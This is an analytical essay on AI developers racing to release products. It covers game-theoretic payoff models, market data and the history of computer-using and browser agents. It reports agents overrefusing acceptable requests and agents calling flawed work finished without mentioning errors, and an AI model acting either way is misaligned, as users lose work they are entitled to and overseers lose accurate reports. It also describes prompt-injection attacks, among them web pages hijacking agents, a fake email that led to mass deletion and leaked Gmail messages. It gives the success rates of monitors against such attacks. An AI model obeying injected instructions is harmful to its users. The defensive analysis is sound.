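Developers can end up racing carelessly even when they would all prefer to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats this as a collective action problem. It uses "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety. The companies can still compete over everything else.

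Take two companies, and let p be the probability that the first assigns to the second being careful. The first company gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. It should be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions for cooperation from this inequality. A company is more likely to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful too (a higher p), if it benefits more from shared caution (a higher a), and if it loses less by being careful alone (a higher b). It also helps if the company gains less by exploiting the other's caution (a lower c) and if shared carelessness harms it more (a lower d).

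Customers, courts and regulators can change these payoffs. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and the market make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, and it can harm people who never bought it, such as a stranger who receives an agent's misdirected email.

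Trust between rivals can also keep growing or keep eroding, because a company that sees a rival become less careful has a reason to follow. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) give some support for this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

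The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But an opponent's Unsafe move almost doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead.

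These last results came from exploratory analysis after the main hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. The players also risked only their own winnings and were not running companies. Still, the experiment suggests that telling developers about a danger may have less effect than removing the sense that a rival is pulling ahead.

### An invented example: test, preview or launch

This example uses invented figures. Two firms have each built an agent for a market worth 100, and each must choose whether to test its agent first or launch without testing. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If one launches while the other tests, the launcher takes 70 and the tester 30. A firm that launches without testing expects to lose 12 through refunds, lawsuits and departing customers.

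If both firms test, each gets 50. But if one firm's rival is testing, that firm can get 70 − 12 = 58 by launching. If the rival launches, the firm gets 30 by testing and 50 − 12 = 38 by launching. Each firm does better by launching in both cases, so both launch and get 38 each, less than the 50 each would get if both tested.

Launching early gains a firm 20 points of market share against either kind of rival, so testing is the better choice only if the expected loss from launching untested exceeds 20 points. Harm to third parties doesn't affect the decision unless the firm has to pay for it. A liability rule that raised each firm's expected loss from 12 points to 21 would lead both to test.

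Trust between the firms makes no difference here, because each does better by launching whatever its rival does. Trust would matter if a faulty agent lost more customers when the rival had a tested one to offer. Suppose the loss is 24 in that case and 12 otherwise. Testing is then better if the rival tests (50 compared with 46), but launching is still better if the rival launches (38 compared with 30). A firm should therefore test if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. A credible public commitment to testing could be enough to keep both firms testing.

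A third option is a preview for a tenth of users. With the original loss of 12, this reduces the expected loss to a tenth, or 1.2. A preview attracts attention and keeps some customers from committing elsewhere, so it takes 60 of the market against a rival that is still testing and 40 against a full launch. The table shows what a firm gets from each choice.

| The firm's choice | Rival tests | Rival previews | Rival launches |
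|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Preview | 58.8 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| Launch | 58 | 48 | 38 |

Previewing is the best choice in every column, so both firms preview and get 48.8 each, only 1.2 less than if both had tested. Competition still prevents them from finishing their tests in private, but it no longer leads them to launch fully.

The result is fragile because previewing wins by only 0.8. A full launch brings 10 more points of market share than a preview but adds 10.8 to expected losses. If a full launch gained more than 10.8 points over a preview, previewing would no longer be the best reply to a rival's preview. Suppose a full launch took 61% of the market against a preview instead of 60%. The launcher would get 49 after expected losses, compared with 48.8 from previewing. A firm facing a launch would get 38 by launching too, but only 37.8 by previewing. Both firms would end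 up launching and getting 38 each, which is 10.8 less than if both had previewed.

The example leaves out what a firm learns from its preview. Including that would make previewing more attractive. The example also assumes that a tenth of the users cause a tenth of the loss. That is reasonable for wrong purchases and misdirected emails, but an attacker who wants to misuse a powerful agent may need only one account.

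In this example, a firm that cared only about profit would choose a preview, and so would a firm that wanted to limit the harm from a launch its rival had forced on it. OpenAI opened Operator to a small group of subscribers, but the group's size alone does not show how much safety influenced the decision. A firm would give better evidence of concern for safety by keeping its preview small after a rival had launched in full.

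### What a later entrant gains

The example gives the early firm a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in users, revenue or data from releasing before rivals. Askell and colleagues list several sources of this advantage: patents and secrets, the difficulty of switching for users, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. But they also point out that coming second can be better, because a later entrant can build on the leader's research without paying for it, knows more about what customers want, faces clearer regulation and can adapt more easily. Some business researchers think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. The paper's warnings about a race to the bottom therefore apply only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

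A later entrant can also learn from the first entrant's failures. If the first agent follows instructions hidden in a product page, every competitor that hears about it can test for the same attack before launching. How much rivals learn depends on how public the failures are. A developer that reports them in detail helps its rivals catch up, so competition can discourage the openness that would make staged releases useful to everyone.

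In the invented example, the 70/30 split holds only if customers don't switch to the tested agent when it arrives. If more than 8 of the market's 100 points move to it, launching early brings less than 62, and subtracting the loss of 12 leaves less than the 50 from shared testing. Testing also becomes the better reply to a rival's launch, because the firm that tests ends up with more than 38. Whether waiting is the better choice depends heavily on how easily people can switch agents, and linked accounts and stored preferences make switching harder.

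*A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) models two players who each decide when to move and earn something while they wait. Once one has moved, the other can keep earning, possibly at a better rate, but it also bears a penalty for being last, such as the lasting loss of customers who found "empty shelves". The penalty is fixed when the first player moves, so moving an instant later does not cancel it. For an agent developer, the equivalent would be losing users who have already connected their email and calendar to the rival's product. Rushing out an untested agent the following week would not bring all of them back, so a rival's launch is sometimes a reason to take more time.

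### How quickly a lead fades

Sales data give some idea of how much time a developer has. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Their weekly data run from February 2024 to October 2026 and cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. They counted a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth on sale when it arrived.

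After its first month, the median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. A year later it had about 4% of its starting share left. Newer versions from rivals took roughly four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

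These figures are shares of a fast-growing market, so their decline overstates the fall in income. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the fall would have been 67% to 78%.

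The effect of any single launch is hard to isolate because launches come so close together. Each of the four leading versions that Zhang and colleagues examined closely faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks. Across all versions, an older one lost about 23% of its share in the four weeks after such a release, and about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one. The estimate that rivals account for four-fifths of the lost share comes instead from tracking which versions gained the share that others lost. It assumes that a version's appeal stays constant once it is at least 26 weeks old. If that age is set between 12 and 45 weeks, the estimate stays between 76% and 90%, but if it is set at a year, the estimate drops to 53%.

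If rivals' progress causes the decline, a finished model becomes less competitive while it is being tested before release. At the measured rate of about 7% a week, a frontier version delayed by four weeks would lose roughly a quarter of the revenue share it would otherwise have had. This gives developers a strong incentive to shorten tests, at least in a market where customers can change models by editing one line of code.

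Developers may time their releases around their rivals' launches. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. If the other developers' 22 frontier releases had fallen at random over that period, the median gap would have been three to four weeks. The shorter gap is consistent with Anthropic responding to its rivals, or holding releases ready until a rival launches. But Anthropic had only eight frontier releases in the sample, and companies that buy the same generation of chips may finish their models at about the same time.

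Zhang and colleagues also built a model of the release race. Two identical developers decide every month whether to pay a fixed cost and release their latest model or to keep selling the old one. The best available technology improves steadily, and customers choose by capability. The outcome depends on the cost of a release, measured against the market's annual revenue:

| Cost of a release | Releases per developer each year | Typical wait after the rival's release |
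|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.8% | 4 to 6 | 1 to 2 months |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |
| 4% to 6% | 1.2 to 1.5 | 5 to 6 months |

Where a stable pattern exists, the developers take turns and never release in the same month. Each release makes the rival's current model less valuable, which gives the rival a reason to release a new one, but doing so immediately would waste part of the next improvement. Because the cost of a release includes evaluation and safety work, more expensive testing would lead to fewer, larger steps, which complicates the argument that developers should take small ones.

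In the same model, a planner maximizing the combined benefit to developers and customers would release more often than the competitors do. The calculation leaves out accidents and misuse, so it provides little evidence about safety.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most of them make applications and want to be able to switch models. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the model developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. An agent can replace its model without losing its users. As applications on OpenRouter moved to newer models, a frontier version's share fell by about 5% a week within personal agents and similar applications, and by about 9% a week within coding agents. These rates reflect how long applications keep using a model, which may be much shorter than the time a person keeps using an agent.

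A developer's technical lead also lasted longer than any one version. After a release that put a developer well ahead, its average lead over the main competitors fell by about a third in six months and by three-fifths in a year. The extra revenue showed no measurable decline over that year, although the estimate is very uncertain. Being first with a particular model seems to bring a short advantage. The advantage could last longer for a product that people build habits around, but the OpenRouter data are not enough to tell whether it does.

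### Holding a model back so that defenders can prepare

Delay gives the developer more time to find faults, which is the only safety benefit considered so far. It can also give other people time to protect themselves. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a laboratory whose new AI can find software flaws. Software makers could use it to repair the flaws, and attackers could use it to exploit them. The laboratory chooses how many weeks the defenders have the new model while the attackers still have the previous one.

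Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks in the model. An attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model.

The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why a head start helps defenders. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker working on a single flaw takes about 7 weeks on average to develop an exploit, while the defender takes about 10 to ship a patch. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both but leaves the attacker ahead. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks on average, which puts the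 defender slightly ahead, although the attacker still finishes first almost half the time.

The laboratory in the model wants to protect defenders but is worse off for each week it delays. Its best choice is to give defenders access 24 weeks before everyone else if there are two flaws to fix, or 12 weeks if there is one. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week head start lowers attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. When Landolt and colleagues varied the capability estimates, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

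The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of days. The success probabilities came from five simulated security experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who converted benchmark results into weekly rates. No public data exist on what a week of delay costs a laboratory, so the authors chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. The model also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got, and that the laboratory counts the defenders' losses as its own, which a company under commercial pressure may not do.

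In the OpenRouter figures, a frontier version loses three-quarters of its revenue share in 20 weeks, so a 24-week head start for defenders looks very long. The laboratory could charge the defenders for early access, but it would probably still lose much of the revenue it would have earned from other customers.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but it could eliminate the protection defenders get from early access. If a rival publicly released an equally capable model in week six, attackers could use that model from then on. The first laboratory would gain little for defenders by waiting another 18 weeks, and it would still bear the cost of the delay. A long head start requires a technical lead or rivals who also wait, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

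## October 2024 to January 2025: Anthropic releases a computer-using agent before OpenAI

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic gave software developers a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. OpenAI was working on a similar agent, Operator, but did not release it until January 23, 2025. Both companies knew that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack such an agent. OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator because of this risk, whereas Anthropic thought it better to face such problems early, while its models were weak.

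### How Claude used a computer

Anthropic called the new ability "computer use" and released it as a public beta. Developers could use it through Anthropic's API or Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

Claude received a screenshot, counted how many pixels the cursor had to travel to reach a button, and replied with a command to click there. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes accurate counting as critical. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised at how quickly Claude learned to use others. For safety, Anthropic kept Claude off the internet during this training, but Sherwood News pointed out that the beta had no such restriction.

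Developers supplied the computer that Claude operated, so each decided which files and accounts Claude could reach. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, Willison (2024) describes running Anthropic's demonstration in a container, an isolated software environment on his own machine. Claude searched his website and compiled a short program, but failed at Sudoku.

On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks in real desktop software, Claude scored 14.9% using only screenshots and 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system scored just under 8%, and people generally score 70% to 75%. Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. It saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage, and during another it left a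 coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. In a red "Caution" box in its documentation, it warned that Claude might follow instructions in a web page or image even when they conflicted with the user's, and suggested isolating Claude from sensitive data.

### Computer use in 2026

By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test on which Claude had earlier scored 14.9%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person only about two minutes, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best model completed 20.6% of these tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

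Scores on the longer tasks have risen since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% with partial credit on the tasks that work offline. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for full completion, though Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading.

Agents now do shorter office work almost perfectly. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), three models score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. The remaining errors are easy to overlook. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, across stronger and weaker models, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no problem.

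### Anthropic's case for going early

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Under that policy, Anthropic found that Claude remained at AI Safety Level 2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, even when it could use a computer. It expected later models to need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they could contribute to catastrophes. Anthropic judged it better to add computer use before then and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high" than to give a much more dangerous model control of a computer before having any experience of how such agents fail.

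This applies the general argument for iterative deployment to the order in which abilities arrive. Later events support its premise that more dangerous models were coming. GPT-6 Astra is among the best models at using a computer, and OpenAI also rates its cybersecurity capabilities Critical because it can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. A company that waited until 2026 to release a computer-using agent would have had to learn about stray clicks and hijacked browsers with a model like that.

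A model's weakness gives less protection against prompt injection, however, because an agent that fails at most of its tasks can still carry out one short malicious instruction. Willison reported that, soon after the launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could hijack Claude by asking it to download and launch a file called "Support Tool". The harm from such an attack depends on what the computer contains, so the container probably protected developers more than Claude's lack of skill did. The Level 2 rating concerned catastrophic risks, so it did not rule out smaller harms such as the theft of one person's email.

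Anthropic's argument also supports releasing the agent early better than it supports releasing it widely. Anthropic could have found many of the same problems with fifty chosen developers. Opening the beta to all developers brought more varied use, but Anthropic then had to rely on each one to follow its advice about isolating the agent.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting, and Zaremba's criticism

In early January 2025, The Information reported that concern about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's agent. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* repeats The Information's example of a malicious site that instructs a shopping agent to log in to the user's email and steal credit card details. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude to a danger it had acknowledged.

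Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a public post that Anthropic had released its agent "without any safety mitigations", and that he could only imagine the reaction if OpenAI had done the same. Barlow quotes the post in *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon*.

Taken literally, the accusation was false, because Anthropic had built classifiers, programs that flag harmful uses of the new skill. With a US election two weeks away, it had also added measures to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. The American and British AI safety institutes had tested the upgraded model before its release.

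But most of these measures deal with users who want to do harm. Zaremba's criticism had some merit on prompt injection, the danger that worried OpenAI. To protect well-meaning users whose agent had been hijacked, Anthropic's launch posts offered mainly warnings and a container to run the agent in. The posts don't describe a monitor for injected text or a requirement that the agent ask the user before buying something.

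The two companies were also serving different people. Developers who can set up a container can probably act on a warning about isolation, but someone ordering groceries may not read it. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's agent with the version of OpenAI's agent offered to developers in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), that version went only to selected developers and included checks for injected instructions and sensitive websites. OpenAI supplied a container and advised developers to isolate the agent and review its actions. Willison thought that developers would again have to run the isolated environment themselves. OpenAI thus divided the work with developers much as Anthropic had, but it added more safeguards and gave fewer users access.

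OpenAI's position also has a weakness, because waiting helps only if defences improve in the meantime, and so far none is complete. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was still training an AI attacker to find new prompt injections, and The Decoder wrote that the company expected the work to take years. A developer that insisted on a full solution would not have released an agent by then. OpenAI's caution is easier to defend as a decision to wait for particular safeguards that it could build and measure.

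### Operator and its safeguards

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Subscribers didn't need a container, because OpenAI ran the browser on its own computers. *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the company planned to add the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale", but not what result would give it that confidence.

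OpenAI chose Operator's safeguards based on how severe a mistake could be and how easily the user could reverse it. Buying the wrong shoes is a minor mistake, so Operator could shop but had to ask the user before placing the order. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI trained it to refuse stock trades, banking transactions and decisions about job applicants.

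When a site required a password or payment details, Operator handed control to the user, and OpenAI took no screenshots while the user typed. On email and financial sites, watch mode paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the site. The injection monitor paused it if suspicious text appeared on screen.

OpenAI's staff first tested the agent without these safeguards, ready to step in before it did harm. The company then added protections and asked outside testers in twenty countries to get around them. Some testers built mock websites, databases and emails to avoid hurting anyone. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited group that it could monitor closely because such tests might miss the worst real-world problems.

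### What the tests found

| What OpenAI tested | Size of the test | Result in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without safeguards | 100 tasks | 13 mistakes, 5 of them severe or hard to reverse |
| Asking before a risky action | 607 tasks | Asked 92% of the time |
| Refusing high-risk tasks, such as banking | Not published | Refused 94% |
| Refusing harmful tasks | Not published | Refused 97% |
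| Obeying injected instructions | 31 scenarios | 23%, compared with 62% without safeguards |
| Attacks the monitor caught | 77 attacks | 76 |
| False alarms by the monitor | 13,704 ordinary screens | 46 |

The five serious mistakes were the misdirected email, the misdated medication reminder, two bulk removals of email labels, and a wrong food order. Asking the user for confirmation did most to reduce the risk from such mistakes, but Operator did not always ask. If its 92% confirmation rate held evenly across the test, it failed to ask in about 50 of the 607 tasks.

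OpenAI made the test for injected instructions deliberately hard by building it from situations that had fooled earlier versions of the model, so the 23% does not estimate how often attacks would succeed in normal use. When staff reviewed the failures by hand, they found only one truly concerning case, and the monitor caught it. The drop from 62% is the difference between Operator without and with its safeguards, so it does not measure how much of the improvement came in the three months after Anthropic's launch.

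The monitor's near-perfect score measures how well it detects attacks that OpenAI already knew about. After one session with testers uncovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. This suggests that a developer that hosts its own agent can fix a known weakness quickly. But the 79% rate from before the update is probably a better guide to how the monitor would perform against attacks that OpenAI hasn't seen.

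The monitor wrongly flagged about one ordinary screen in 300. If these false alarms were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. Operator also wrongly refused 45% of acceptable requests in OpenAI's standard test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on. It is easier to expect a small group that has signed up for an unfinished product to tolerate such pauses and refusals than to expect it of every ChatGPT user.

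OpenAI also checked whether Operator increased catastrophic risks and rated it Low for biological threats and for the ability to act and copy itself independently. Operator completed 1% of a set of tasks with biological design tools, partly because it misread long strings of characters, such as DNA sequences and passwords for software services. OpenAI had therefore also released its first browser agent while the model was weak, as Anthropic recommended, but the company could not expect this protection to last as models became better at reading screens.

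### What changed in May 2025

After four months, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, and repeated several tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation 94% of the time, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test. Its susceptibility to injected instructions fell from 23% to 20%. On agent-specific tasks, wrongful refusals fell from 30% to 13%, while refusals of illicit activities rose from 97% to 100%. OpenAI left the injection monitor unchanged.

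Two of these gains are small enough that chance could explain much of either. A gain of two percentage points on 607 tasks is about 12 tasks, and three points on 31 scenarios is about one. The fall in wrongful refusals is larger and would have made Operator noticeably more useful.

It is hard to credit the preview's users with any of this improvement. OpenAI trained the new model against these risks with the same datasets and techniques as the old one, so the better underlying model may account for most of the gains. User reports may have helped in other ways, such as by revealing websites to block. But OpenAI published no failure rates from real use in either document, so outsiders cannot compare the preview with the tests that preceded it. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that some of the preview's controls carried over to ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator that month.

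### Did Anthropic's launch hasten OpenAI's?

OpenAI was planning for agents when Anthropic's beta appeared, or very soon after. In October 2024 its product chief, Kevin Weil, told the Financial Times that agents would "hit the mainstream" in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI could be plotting a foray into the world of AI agents*. By November 14, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI executives had told staff to expect a research preview of Operator in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) describes that report and a later one about a delay.

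OpenAI released Operator in January, as planned. The reported delay over prompt injection probably either came before mid-November or meant only that OpenAI was behind its rivals. Neither The Decoder nor Landymore mentions an earlier date that OpenAI missed.

No published evidence shows that Anthropic's launch led OpenAI to release Operator earlier. The three weeks between that launch and the Bloomberg report were very little time to start building an agent, but enough to change a release date. Willison noticed that Operator's interface looked very similar to Anthropic's demonstration, with a chat panel on the left and the agent's screen on the right. OpenAI may have borrowed the layout, but that isn't evidence that it changed its schedule. An internal launch plan from before October 22 would be much better evidence.

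OpenAI also had rivals besides Anthropic. Microsoft had added automation to its Copilot assistant, and Google was preparing a browser agent for tasks such as shopping and booking travel. In November, The Decoder called Google's agent Project Jarvis and expected it in December. Google presented a similar agent that month, Project Mariner, but let only a small group of trusted testers use it. The blog post *Why OpenAI is Delaying AI Agents* (2025) nevertheless counted Google as already competing, so even a closed test could make OpenAI look late. Google's choice also suggests that a large company could wait to open an agent to developers even after Anthropic had done so.

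OpenAI also kept its first release small after a rival had gone further, which is some evidence that it cared about safety as well as market share. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have lost little by waiting. Anthropic was offering developers a component that they had to set up themselves, while OpenAI was selling subscribers a finished service, so few of OpenAI's customers could have switched. The Pro plan's high price would also have limited the number of users, whatever the tests had found.

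## 2025: browser agents reach subscribers while prompt injection remains unsolved

Between July and October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity released four agents that, like Operator, could act on websites. Three were open from launch to every subscriber on at least one plan. OpenAI and Anthropic warned users that their safeguards against prompt injection were incomplete.

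### Four releases in four months

| | ChatGPT agent | Comet | Claude for Chrome | Atlas (agent mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2025 | July 17 | July 9 | August 26 | October 21 |
| First users | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Perplexity Max subscribers and some people from a waiting list | 1,000 Max subscribers | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac |
| Permissions | Browser, terminal and connected apps on OpenAI's computer | Actions in the user's own browser, including email and purchases | Clicks, typing and forms in the user's own browser, on sites the user allows | Actions in the user's own browser, but no code, downloads or extensions |
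| Safeguards | Confirmations, supervision of some tasks, refusal of bank transfers | Defences against injection and a stop button, with permission requests added later | Confirmations, blocked site categories, early injection detectors | Supervision on sensitive sites, optional logged-out mode |
| Wider release | Enterprise and Education plans after three weeks | Free to everyone after twelve weeks | All Max subscribers after about three months, all paid plans in 2026 | Browser free from the first day, agent mode on paid plans |

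With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI expanded the audience and the tools at the same time. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened Operator's controls, but that the new tools and the larger number of users still raised the overall risk. Expanding both at once also made it harder to tell whether any rise in hijackings came from the terminal, the connected accounts or the new users. OpenAI did limit use to 400 messages a month on Pro and 40 on the other plans, which restricted how many malicious pages each user's agent could encounter.

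As a precaution, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It had no comparable rating for prompt injection.

Atlas moved the agent from OpenAI's computer into the user's own browser, where the user might already be logged in to email or a bank. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists the limits OpenAI placed on the agent, including no access to files or other programs on the computer. OpenAI had spent thousands of hours attacking its own agent, but warned that its safeguards "will not stop every attack".

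Perplexity restricted Comet for a different reason. It staged the rollout to manage demand and keep the service stable, TestingCatalog reported. Millions of people joined the waiting list before Comet became free on October 2, according to PPC Land. Comet could send an email or buy a product from the start, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. The AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an independent record of the product's features, lists a way to stop the agent but no cases where it asked for approval and no published safety results. Perplexity added permission requests in November, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*.

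In April 2025, before launching Comet, Perplexity hired a security firm to look for injection flaws, and the firm's testers got the browser to leak a user's Gmail messages. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) quotes Perplexity's security lead as saying that the company fixed these flaws before launch. But sixteen days after the launch, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported another injection flaw. Chaikin and Sahib write in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A second fix appeared to work by August 13, but after publishing their findings on August 20, they learned that it was also incomplete. Comet became free to everyone six weeks later.

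Rivals may have influenced some of these dates, though the timing could also be a coincidence. Comet came out eight days before ChatGPT agent, and its free version nineteen days before Atlas. ETCentric's *Perplexity Comet Browser Free Globally and Coming to Mobile* quotes TechCrunch's view that Perplexity was competing with Google Chrome and smaller browsers, with OpenAI's browser expected soon. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says that other browser agents were already emerging, which made work on their safety "especially urgent".

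### Claude for Chrome: a preview with published failure rates

Anthropic gave its browser extension to 1,000 subscribers and said it would widen access as its safeguards improved. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical. The first group therefore probably had less to lose than the average subscriber.

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email posing as the employer's security team asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Across all cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types that only work in browsers, the new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

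These tests ran Claude in an autonomous mode that skips most confirmations. Users who kept the default setting had to approve purchases, publishing and the sharing of personal data, which gave them an extra chance to stop an attack. Willison (2025) still called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to imagine when releasing such an agent would be a good idea.

Anthropic had already argued that internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit and the malicious content they encounter. It wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but did not name a figure.

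In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It had built a harder test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and got 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported results for several combinations of model and safeguards:

| Model | No safeguards | Pilot's safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
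| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards around the model. With Sonnet 4, the new safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks from 10.7% to 2.0%. Switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards cut it only to 7.6%. The new safeguards included better classifiers, which scan everything the agent reads and change the agent's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

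The extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, reached every paid plan in 2026. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original evaluation still worked on Anthropic's newest models, so the company replaced it with an evaluation that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Without safeguards, 3.8% of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 5. With the current safeguards, the rate was zero for three models and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's staff judged all the successful attacks to be low in severity.

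In the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed against 16.7% of attacks, about twelve times the 1.4% Anthropic had reported when it widened access. The two tests used different settings and graders, but the main difference was the quality of the attacks. Subscribers that winter were therefore more exposed to a skilled attacker than one would have expected from the 1.4% figure.

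As the measured rates fell, Anthropic gave Claude more freedom. In the pilot, Anthropic had called permissions the first line of defence. By default, Claude now carries out any action that a classifier judges safe and in line with the request. Anthropic also offers a setting that skips the approvals and the automatic check, for tasks in which the user completely trusts every site, file and app.

### From a test rate to real harm

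The number of successful attacks depends on how many attacks the agents encounter as well as on the failure rate. Suppose, using two invented figures, that each user gives an agent ten tasks a day and that one task in 10,000 involves a page or email containing an attack. A pilot with 1,000 users would encounter one attack a day, and at a failure rate of 11.2%, an attack would succeed about every nine days. A million users would encounter 1,000 attacks a day, and at a failure rate of 1.4%, about 14 would succeed. Successful attacks would rise 125-fold even though the failure rate fell by seven-eighths. To keep them at the pilot's level, Anthropic would have to reduce the failure rate to about one in 9,000.

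By mid-2026, Anthropic had come fairly close on one test. It reported an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against its collection of known techniques, which in this example would mean fewer than one success a day among a million users. The stronger test described above shows why a figure for known techniques may be too optimistic.

The invented exposure rate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and two universities, examines injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites over a year. The researchers started with about 1.1 million distinct pages, most of which automatic filters had marked as suspicious, and judged that 58,036 contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. These attacks do occur outside laboratories, but because the sample was mostly suspicious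 pages, the count does not show how often an ordinary user encounters one.

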